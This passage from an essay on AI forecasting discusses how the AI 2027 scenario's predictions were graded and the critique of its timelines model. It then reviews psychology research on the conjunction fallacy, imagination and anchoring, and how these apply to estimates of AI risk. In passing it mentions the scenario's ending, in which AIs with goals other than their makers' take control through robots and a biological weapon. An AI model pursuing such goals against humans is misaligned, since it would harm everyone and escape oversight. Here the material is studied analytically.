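The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged these results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Suppose the seven computing predictions all scored 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, all scored 50%. The plain mean would be 73%, while the mean of the five category averages would be 60%.

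Their reason is sensible, since they are fairly sure how much computing power companies will have and much less sure what AI will be able to do with it, so seven predictions about computing power shouldn't decide the result. But the choice moves the forecast by up to a year. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that range becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the authors' calculation. At 84%, it becomes 25 to 39 months, so superintelligence would arrive in the summer of 2028. The authors then delayed their forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

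In July 2026 they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%. The August range of 70–90% came from a somewhat different set of predictions, since the AI Futures Project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The rise from 65 to 75 to 90 may therefore partly reflect the change in predictions, as well as any acceleration.

A forecast can be checked against outcomes without a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey that asked people for numbers. Respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 81%, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A forecast with probabilities is easier to score than a story, because readers of a story in which an AI gets 85% can't tell whether 80% would have surprised its author.

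A detailed scenario adds an order of events. If events follow roughly that order but more slowly, the forecasters can stretch the rest of the timeline to match. This assumes that a delay in 2025 is evidence about the speed of progress in 2027, and Kokotajlo doesn't rely heavily on that assumption. In August 2026, the grading of the scenario's predictions moved his forecast for automated coding by one month.

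Grading a scenario's predictions also tests only the part of the story that has already happened. *AI 2027* is a warning because of its claims about whether an AI shares its makers' goals. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that such claims are close to untestable until something goes badly wrong, while predictions about benchmark scores and revenue get strict grades.

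### Do the appendices lend the story unearned rigour?

*AI 2027* came with long research supplements, including a computer model of when a superhuman AI coder would arrive. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of that model. He complained that attaching a shaky model to a gripping story had led people to treat the story as rigorous research, and even to base life decisions on it.

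Much of the dispute concerned one curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the coding tasks the AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a tiny fraction of a second. Titotal also showed that several quite different curves fit the past data and give very different dates.

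AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the infinite horizon. An AI that is better than humans at everything can do any task a human can, however long it takes, so its horizon has no limit. The project admitted that its reasoning had been underdeveloped at publication and that the code contained a bug. It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections and improvements moved the median date for a superhuman coder in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

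They also gave a more general answer, close to Hickman's defence of probabilities. They think people who have to guess when AGI will arrive, such as someone deciding whether to go to law school, do better with intuition plus a flawed model than with intuition alone.

I think this justifies building the model but doesn't answer the complaint about how it looked next to the story. A correction of 27 months is large for a story that reaches superintelligence in less than three years. The team also took the story's 2027 date from Kokotajlo's median at the time, not from the model. Lifland told Filan that the timelines work came later and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the supplement mainly explained the team's reasoning. The story's computing figures did come from the research. In August 2026 Lifland added that his own guess of 2030 for a superhuman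 coder now looked better than the model's December 2028.

The graphs also made the forecast harder to score, because the team had publicised a curve that did not match its model. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model but only 0.66 times the pace of the publicised curve. A reader who took the graph as the prediction would therefore conclude that progress had fallen well behind, even though the authors can say, based on the model, that it is on schedule.

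### Could a story about a race help to cause one?

Some readers also worried that *AI 2027* could help cause the race it describes. In the scenario, China steals America's best AI, and a lead of a few months drives everyone's decisions. An American official who believes this may want to speed up and lock China out, and Chinese officials would see that and speed up too. A bare probability of a race seems less likely to have this effect, since it doesn't include a prediction of what an opponent will do next.

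*AI 2027* says that it aims at accuracy and is not urging anything, but that describes the intent behind it rather than its effect. The plot is a better defence. In the ending where America keeps racing, America loses everything along with China, so an official who finishes the story has little reason to want the race. Company leaders were also predicting AGI within five years before *AI 2027* came out, and officials did not need a story to notice those predictions. Scenario scrutiny even works against the idea of a race, because it makes people who want to win one explain what they would do afterwards.

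In the hopeful ending, the company slows down for only a few months, rivalry with China remains strong, and things go well partly by luck. A reader could reasonably conclude that a longer pause is unrealistic, and that belief makes races more likely.

Nobody has measured whether the story changed any government's plans. The AI Futures Project had predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power in the middle of 2026, but it reported that August that this did not seem to have happened. This is only slight evidence against a self-fulfilling prophecy, because many other things shape Chinese policy.

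The opposite effect would complicate scoring. If governments slowed AI down because *AI 2027* alarmed them, the pace multiplier would fall, and the forecast would get a worse grade because its warning had worked.

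## Why does added detail make a story less likely but easier to believe?

Every event added to a story is one more thing that has to happen for the whole story to come true. In probability theory, this is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which means that two events together are never more likely than either one alone. If A is "China steals America's best AI" and B is "the two countries race to superintelligence", every future with both events includes the theft, but the theft could also happen without the race. A forecaster who gives the theft a 30% chance therefore can't give the theft and the race together a 40% chance.

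A story quickly becomes improbable as steps are added, even if each step seems likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and its writer gives each an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Small errors in the estimates for each step change this result a lot. At 90% per step, the whole story would have a 35% chance, and at 70%, less than 3%.

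The probabilities people give to each step of a scenario may well be too high. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) proposed that people overestimate how likely an outcome is when they are told both the outcome and its condition, for example that a barrel of oil will cost more than $85 if Iran stops supplying crude. Each step of a scenario is a prediction of this kind.

The 11% is only the chance of reaching the end by this route. If the tenth step is that AI takes control from humans, the total chance of a takeover is at least 11%, and it could be much higher if there are other routes.

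A combination of events can't be more likely than any one of those events alone, but people often judge that it is. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

The best-known test with forecasts comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Both chose from nine values between "less than .01%" and "50% or more". The forecasters also judged a question about oil, and 245 Canadian students judged a similar pair about a flood.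 These are the average estimates (geometric means):

| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russia invades Poland) |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices rise dramatically) |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California causes it) |

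The forecasters thought an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. A diplomatic break seems fairly likely after an invasion, and this raises the estimate for both events together. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a fall in consumption thinks of prices anyway.

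Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age described a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

The added detail can be a motive as well as a physical cause. Students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. Among those given the finding that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than drug addiction, compared with 50% of those told that he had done so "to prevent him from talking to the police". In problems like this one, adding a motive raised the judged likelihood when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself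 and would not have occurred to people unprompted.

A good scenario writer looks for such details. Readers of *AI 2027* may wonder why a company would keep running an AI it has reason to distrust. The theft by China gives the company a motive, because a rival is now only months behind. This makes the company's recklessness easier to believe, but it makes the whole story less likely, because the theft must happen too.

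A weakness of the Istanbul result is that each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. At least one of the two averages must be wrong, but the experiment cannot show which. Perhaps the forecasters who considered the diplomatic break alone didn't think of Poland, and their 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that people may overestimate the events that fit a good story, underestimate the others, or both.

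The same doubt applies to a reader who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1% before reading a scenario and at 5% afterwards. The detail may have misled her, or she may have learned of a route she had overlooked. A researcher could check by asking her how likely a takeover is by any route and how likely it is by the route in the story. If she gives the story's route the higher number, she has committed the conjunction fallacy. If her total has risen and the story's route accounts for only part of that total, the change may be reasonable.

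### Does the wording explain the fallacy?

Most of the argument about wording has been over a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the combination. In case students had misunderstood the word "probable", another group was asked which statement they would bet on for $10, and 56% still chose the combination. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated both statements on a scale, 36% made the error of rating the combination as more probable.

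The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that the ambiguity of "and" helps explain why people rate a woman as more likely to be a "bank teller and feminist" than a "bank teller". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. If "bank tellers and feminists" is read the same way, it describes a larger group than "bank tellers" does. In one of Hertwig's experiments, 30% of the participants who judged the phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" spontaneously asked which meaning he had in mind.

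Hertwig and Kahneman then ran three experiments, with the psychologist Mellers as arbiter, and reported them in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Each participant saw only one of the descriptions below and estimated how many of 100 women like Linda would fit it. Hertwig used the wording "and are" to try to rule out the "either" reading. The experiments differed in how many other categories, such as high school teachers, participants also judged. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the version that had no other categories, with 1,032 people online.

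| Description | 2001, one other category | 2001, no others | 2001, five others | 2021, no others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank tellers | 25 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 40 | 30 | 26 | 19 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40 | 22 | 23 | 20 |

In 2001, Hertwig's wording removed the effect only when participants judged nothing else. Kahneman argued that people analyse a description more carefully when they see it alone, but go by resemblance when they compare several. He and Hertwig still disagreed at the end. In the larger study, the effect appeared with both wordings and was about equally strong, which counts against Hertwig. Tentori and Crupi (2011) also reject, on theoretical grounds, the argument that an ambiguous "and" makes people's answers reasonable.

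But the effect does not appear in every story. Both teams also described James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and asked how many men like him would be Republicans, or Republicans and artists. Participants in the 2021 study gave slightly lower estimates for the combination (15) than for "Republicans" alone (18), as the rule requires. Tversky and Kahneman had designed their problems to produce errors and warned that the results do not show how common such errors are in general.

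Ambiguous wording is also a poor explanation for the forecasts. An analyst in Istanbul might conceivably have read "invasion and suspension" as "either one", but the flood question described an earthquake "causing" a flood, which cannot mean "an earthquake or a flood".

Asking for counts instead of percentages can greatly reduce the error. In another version of the heart-attack question, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages. Only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. However, these students saw both questions, so they could notice that one group contained the other. Someone reading a scenario usually sees only the detailed version. *Burdensome Details* argues that learning to correct the mistake in a side-by-side comparison is only "slapping a band-aid on the problem". The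 essay also expresses concern about futurists who write very detailed histories of the future, and about readers who accept a whole package of claims because a few central ones sound strong.

### Imagining and explaining an event

A story can also make an event seem more likely by getting people to picture it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups'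 predictions of the team's record did not differ.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. Researchers had previously thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people work out how it could happen. Carroll's result suggests that imagining the event is enough. If the same is true of AI scenarios, we can't tell much about the quality of a scenario's reasoning from whether readers find it convincing.

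Imagining an event can also change what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe.

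Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and explained the effect differently. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile they neglect the alternatives, and afterwards they stay more confident in the claim. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true will have the same effect. Reading a scenario appears to be such a task, because to follow the events of late 2027 readers must accept for the moment what happened in early 2027. But the participants in Carroll's experiments imagined the events themselves, and readers who are given the images may respond differently.

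Trying to imagine an event may also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture, because, according to Sherman and colleagues, people judge likelihood partly by how easily they can picture the event. The title of their study indicates that imagining a disease could raise or lower the perceived chance of catching it, depending on how easy it was to imagine.

Vague warnings about AI could be less convincing because they are hard to picture. Someone who tries and fails to imagine an AI much cleverer than any human taking over the world may conclude that it can't happen. The race ending of *AI 2027* describes robots and a biological weapon, which are easier to imagine. But the ease of picturing these details is no better evidence about the risk than the difficulty of picturing something vaguer.

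Detail can also make an outcome seem less likely when it comes with numbers. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants then rated how likely infection was by moving a slider with no numbers on it, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100:

- Those who read only about the total chance gave an average rating of 56.
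- Those who also read a list of seven kinds of flea that could carry the infection gave 61.
- Those who saw the list with a probability for each flea, such as 8%, gave 48.

In another experiment, participants considered a medicine that caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. They thought a headache less likely when told that the medicine also caused headaches in another 0.001% through a second protein, although this raised the total. Karmarkar and Kupor think that each low figure prompts thoughts about why the outcome might not happen. A list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe might therefore alarm people, but adding a small percentage beside each item might reassure them, even if the total were the same. The experiments tested alternative causes, any one of which was sufficient, so they do not show how people would respond to ten steps that must all occur, each marked "80%".

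### One story out of many

The conjunction rule doesn't work as an objection to scenarios in general, because it would also count against a scenario that turned out to be correct. Whatever happens will be one particular course of events, and a full description of it in advance would have seemed absurdly specific. Defenders of detailed scenarios say that a writer with a wide range of futures in mind can introduce that range to outsiders by describing one of them, much as a journalist might describe one family to show what a recession is like. The family is a useful example even though most others differ from it in details such as the number of children.

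If a scenario is just one of many ways a broader claim could come true, refuting the scenario does little to weaken the claim. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20%, and one story accounts for one percentage point of that. If a critic proves that story impossible, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 19/99, which is still just over 19%.

An objection to one step in a story matters more when many other stories need the same step. Lifland told Filan that the outcome is overdetermined once everyone defers to AIs that run everything and have the wrong goals. The biological weapon was just the mechanism the team chose. Showing that this weapon would not work would barely weaken the argument, but showing that AI systems reliably keep the goals their makers intend would remove most of the 20%, because nearly every story of this type depends on AIs having other goals.

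This defence goes too far if the writer answers every objection with a new story, because the claim then becomes impossible to criticize. At some point the writer has to say which steps are necessary for the disaster.

Judging a risk by one story can also make it seem too small. Tversky and Kahneman point out that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. In their example, the success of a careful plan is easy to imagine as a series of steps, while each way it could fail seems far-fetched, even if the failures together are just as likely. *AI 2040* tells the story of a plan that works, so readers may find it too believable for the same reason they may find the race ending of *AI 2027* too believable.

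### Lifland's trade-off

Lifland told Filan that *AI 2027* aimed to be "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we ...". A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman make a similar point about forecasts in general. They define the expected value of a message as the information it would give if true, multiplied by the probability that it is true. By that measure, a narrow range can be a better forecast than a wide one that is more likely to be right.

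The AI's goals show how much a single detail can lower a story's probability. The team made itself choose one hypothesis, that the AI would come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Even at the higher figure, the conjunction rule limits any story that includes it to a 20% chance, before accounting for the dates, the theft or the committee's vote.

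If a writer chose the most likely event at every point to keep the story probable, the result would be too calm, as Lifland warned. With a 3% chance of a shock each month, at least one shock in two years is slightly more likely than none (52% to 48%). Yet the story without any shocks is still far more likely than any other single story. One in which the only shock comes in the seventh month, for example, has a chance of about 1.5%. With five independent kinds of shock, each at 3% a month, the calm story's chance falls to 2.6%. It is still the most likely single story, but it gives a very poor idea of what the two years will be like.

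*AI 2027* therefore mixes the most likely story with a sample, since its main points are the team's best guesses and many of its details are not. A true sample would leave unusual events to chance, for instance by rolling dice for each month. Some of these shocks would be unrelated to the rest of the plot, so the story would lose some of the causal links that made the invasion of Poland so persuasive. It would show more fairly how eventful the future may be, but readers would probably find it harder to believe.

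## How strong is anchoring, and does it affect estimates of AI risk?

If AI overtakes humans in 2027 in a scenario, that date may influence a reader's own estimate even if she doesn't believe the story. The classic demonstration of this effect, called anchoring, comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Offering money for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

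Anchoring may also help explain why long stories seem too likely. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Bar-Hillel in which most people chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, rather than once from a bag with 50%. Seven reds in a row have only a 48% chance, but people seem to start from the 90% and not adjust down far enough. In the same way, a reader who gives each of a scenario's ten steps an 80% chance may estimate the chance of the whole scenario at well above the correct 11%.

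### What the replications found

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four questions from a 1995 anchoring study by Jacowitz and Kahneman. They had 36 samples, mostly American, with more than 5,000 people answering each question. High anchors led to significantly higher estimates than low anchors in every sample:

| Question | Gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups, in standard deviations |
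| --- | --- |
| Babies born per day in the United States | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 1.79 |
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 1.17 |

These are very large effects for psychology, but the anchors in the replication gave people information about the answer. The replication told people whether the true value was above or below the anchor, while the original 1995 study asked them. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes this difference and finds that the raw gaps between the groups were smaller in the replication, although they were larger when measured in standard deviations.

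In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results from the literature. The average effect was about 0.83 standard deviations, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' preference for positive findings. The effect varied enormously between experiments. It was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the question, or when it merely appeared near the question. The most famous anchoring experiment used a random number from a wheel of fortune, which is one of these less reliable kinds of anchor.

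### Computing an anchoring index

Standard deviations don't tell us how many years a date in a story might add to or take off someone's estimate. An anchoring index does this more directly:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* gives the figures for one of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, the length of the Mississippi. People who first considered 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, and those who first considered 2,000 miles gave 1,500. The index is (1,500 − 300) ÷ (2,000 − 70), or 0.62. For the wheel of fortune, it is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36.

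Suppose researchers write two versions of an AI scenario that differ only in when AGI arrives, 2028 or 2040. Readers of the early version give a median of 2040 for AGI in the real world, and readers of the late version give 2046. The index is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. If a third group reads neither version and gives a median of 2050, both versions have moved readers towards an earlier date. The index alone would not show this, because it measures only the effect of changing the scenario's date.

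The index also doesn't distinguish errors from sensible changes of mind. If people know nothing about the Mississippi and have good reason to think the experimenter picked a reasonable number, they should take that number into account in their estimates.

### Random numbers and numbers in the background

Anchoring is less reliable when people say what they would pay for something. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reviews a 2003 experiment and later attempts to repeat it. In the original, 55 business students considered paying the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for goods such as a bottle of wine. Students with higher digits then offered much more. A Swedish team got similar results, but two teams that set the anchor by rolling dice in front of participants found no effect. Perhaps people assume a social security number is relevant if a researcher asks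 for it. In a related experiment, about a third of participants said the anchor was informative, but the link between anchor and answer was four times weaker among them than among the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of this type, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments suggested.

Numbers that people merely see seem to have almost no effect on their estimates. In a 2008 experiment, 207 participants predicted what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. The average answer was 58% if the phone was called the P97 and 52% if it was called the P17. *Many Labs 2* repeated this with 6,826 people and got 50% and 49%. The original team had used paper in case the number keys on a keyboard interfered, but 1,112 people who took the test on paper showed no effect either. *Do Incidental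 Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks et al., 2020) also found no effect of background numbers in three studies, although standard anchoring worked well in the same studies. Shanks and colleagues concluded that people have to think explicitly about an anchor for it to affect their estimates.

Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reanalysed the published experiments on background numbers and estimated that the true effect was close to zero. The most convincing exception was an auction of 1,477 classic cars, in which the price of one car had a small effect on the price of the next. Bidders had just been paying attention to the earlier price, and it had some relevance because it was also for a car.

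This suggests that the year in the title of *AI 2027* has little effect on someone who scrolls past it. Reading the scenario and considering whether 2027 is too early is much closer to what participants do in the standard anchoring experiment.

### Why would a date in a story change an estimate?

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for anchoring, which lead to different predictions about how a scenario affects its readers, such as how a story set in 2027 affects someone who would otherwise find any year from 2035 to 2070 plausible for AGI.

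If people start from the anchor and adjust, she moves forward from 2027 until she reaches a year that seems plausible, and stops at about 2035. If she had started from 2100, she would have stopped at about 2070. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated insufficient adjustment by giving students five seconds to estimate 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 or the same numbers in reverse order. The median answer was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't adjust upward enough.

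On this account, readers in a hurry should stay closer to the story's date. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of time in four studies with 898 people. In one, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that gave, for example, half the true length as a minimum or double it as a maximum. High anchors added almost 1,600 km to the average estimate. A time limit cut the typical time taken from 266 to 124 seconds but did not significantly increase the anchors' effect. This was a weak test of pressure, because people with the limit didn't report feeling more hurried. The other three studies found no effect of time either. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model, though they still think that some model of adjustment is the most promising.

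The mechanism could instead be selective recall. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that comparing something with an anchor brings information to mind, which people then recall easily when they make their own estimate. According to *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, people look for evidence that fits the anchor. Our reader would ask herself whether AGI could arrive in 2027 and think of how quickly AI has learned to program, but not of shortages of chips or electricity. The story would strengthen the effect by supplying more evidence of the same kind. This resembles Koehler's idea that people who imagine an event temporarily assume it is true and neglect the alternatives. If this explanation is right, the story should also change her other beliefs, such as how soon governments need to prepare.

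Selective recall has not done well in recent tests, and Röseler and colleagues consider it falsified. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, also found that selective recall fitted the overall pattern less well than adjustment or random noise in people's judgements. For example, anchoring increased when participants had to keep something else in mind, as the adjustment model predicts if adjusting takes effort.

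The anchor may also distort the response scale. After a story set in 2027, 2050 may sound very late to a reader who would otherwise have given that year, so she says 2040, although she expects the same future as before. Supporters of this account report that anchors change answers on the scale people have just used but not on similar scales for related questions. If this account is right, the story should not affect her answer when she is asked whether her newborn niece will ever need a job, and a survey of timelines would exaggerate how much the story had changed her mind.

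Finally, readers may treat the date as information. The LessWrong review gives the example of aliens who ask a human whether they built their engine more or less than 40 million years ago. Even someone who knew all about anchoring would use that number to guess the engine's age. This explains why the effect was much larger for American births, which people know little about, than for the distance from San Francisco to New York. It also fits the metastudy, in which anchors had less effect if they were less informative or if people thought they knew more about the subject. Most people know little about AGI, so a scenario's date may affect them strongly. It may be reasonable to move towards a date that a former OpenAI researcher has worked on for months, but it would be a mistake to count the forecast again each time another newspaper repeats it.

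### One in twenty or one in 15 million?

The largest framing effect in an AI risk survey concerns probabilities, not dates. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) debated threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online.

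These graduates first gave percentages, and their answers fell between those of the two groups in the tournament. The institute then went back to them with examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. This time it asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". These are the median estimates:

| Group | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
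| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. By comparison, months of debate during the tournament only halved the experts' estimate, from 6% to 3%, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

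The low figures aren't reliable evidence of what people really believe. A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. At that rate humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, and probably few of the participants would agree with that if asked. Karger's explanation is that people who give a low number often don't distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000. As an example of how loosely people use percentages, he recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about human extinction from AI before putting the chance at about 15%.

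We can't tell from the survey which change lowered the estimates. The second round used a different answer format and different examples, and participants were also answering for a second time, which may have made them suspect that their first answers were too high. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the odds format would be enough to lower the estimates, because people mostly see odds for very unlikely events such as winning the lottery. Another suspected the examples, and suggested showing some people the same rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and showing others odds for common events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. If the estimates fell only for people who saw rare events, the examples would be responsible.

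In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several participants chose the lowest number remaining. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says these participants may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers show that they rank extinction by AI below everything else on the list, but almost nothing about how likely they think it is. Some psychologists propose a similar distortion of scale to explain anchoring in general.

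The effect on dates is probably much smaller. People use calendar years every day and have a fair idea of how far away 2040 is, but most don't have a similar sense of how small a one-in-30-million chance is.

### Would experts change their answers too?

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the "1 in X" test with superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could matter. For example, if the "1 in X" format lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by a factor of 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 260,000.

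Anchors affect experienced people too. According to the chapter *Anchoring effect*, sentencing demands influenced trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of 29 studies of legal decisions, which found that anchors shifted decisions by 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing no anchor. But a judge in an experiment is dealing with a new case, whereas many AI experts had estimated the risk before the tournament. The metastudy found that people who think they know more are less affected, which also suggests that the experts would move less than the public.

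In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing measures of a person's susceptibility are unreliable. Without a better measure, nobody can say which people resist anchors, or whether superforecasters are among them.

Some experts used other people's numbers. Karger remembers one basing a forecast on figures from a book by Toby Ord. A superforecaster objected that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the two made no progress. In effect, the superforecaster thought the expert had anchored on Ord's estimate, which the expert considered evidence.

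Researchers can't check estimates of extinction risk, but they can test question formats on risks whose frequency they know, such as death by lightning. In 2024 the institute was running a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on low and medium probabilities. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats give more accurate answers than others. Karger suggests that, until there is a better method, anyone who uses the extinction estimates check whether their conclusion would be the same at 0.3% as at 3%.

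### Asking for a year or for a probability

Surveys of AI researchers about timelines have a similar problem. A survey question can fix the probability ("By what year is there a 50% chance of AGI?") or the year ("What is the chance of AGI by 2050?"). Both questions are about the same beliefs, so the answers should agree.

Tversky and Kahneman showed that asking people for a value and asking them for a probability may give different results. One group gave a high or low value for each of 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing it so that they thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the true value lay on one side of it. Another group saw the first group's median answers and judged those odds themselves. If the two methods agreed, the second group would have said 9 to 1, but they typically said 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people asked for a value start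 from their best guess and don't move far enough from it, while people asked for a probability start from even odds or from the value in the question.

Suppose that AI researchers are asked by what year AGI will have a 10% chance of arriving, and by what year a 90% chance, and they answer 2030 and 2060. If the same pattern holds, similar researchers asked for the probability of AGI by each of those years will say about 25% for 2030 and 75% for 2060. A journalist could use the second group's answers to report either that AGI is more likely to come very soon or that it is more likely to take a very long time.

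AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times, has found that asking for the probability of AGI by a given year tends to produce later timelines than asking for the year by which AGI has a given probability. A tendency to give answers closer to 50% can't fully explain this, because it wouldn't change the year by which respondents think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The years in the question may also act as anchors. For example, asking about the chance of AGI within 50 years makes respondents consider a distant date they might not have thought of themselves.

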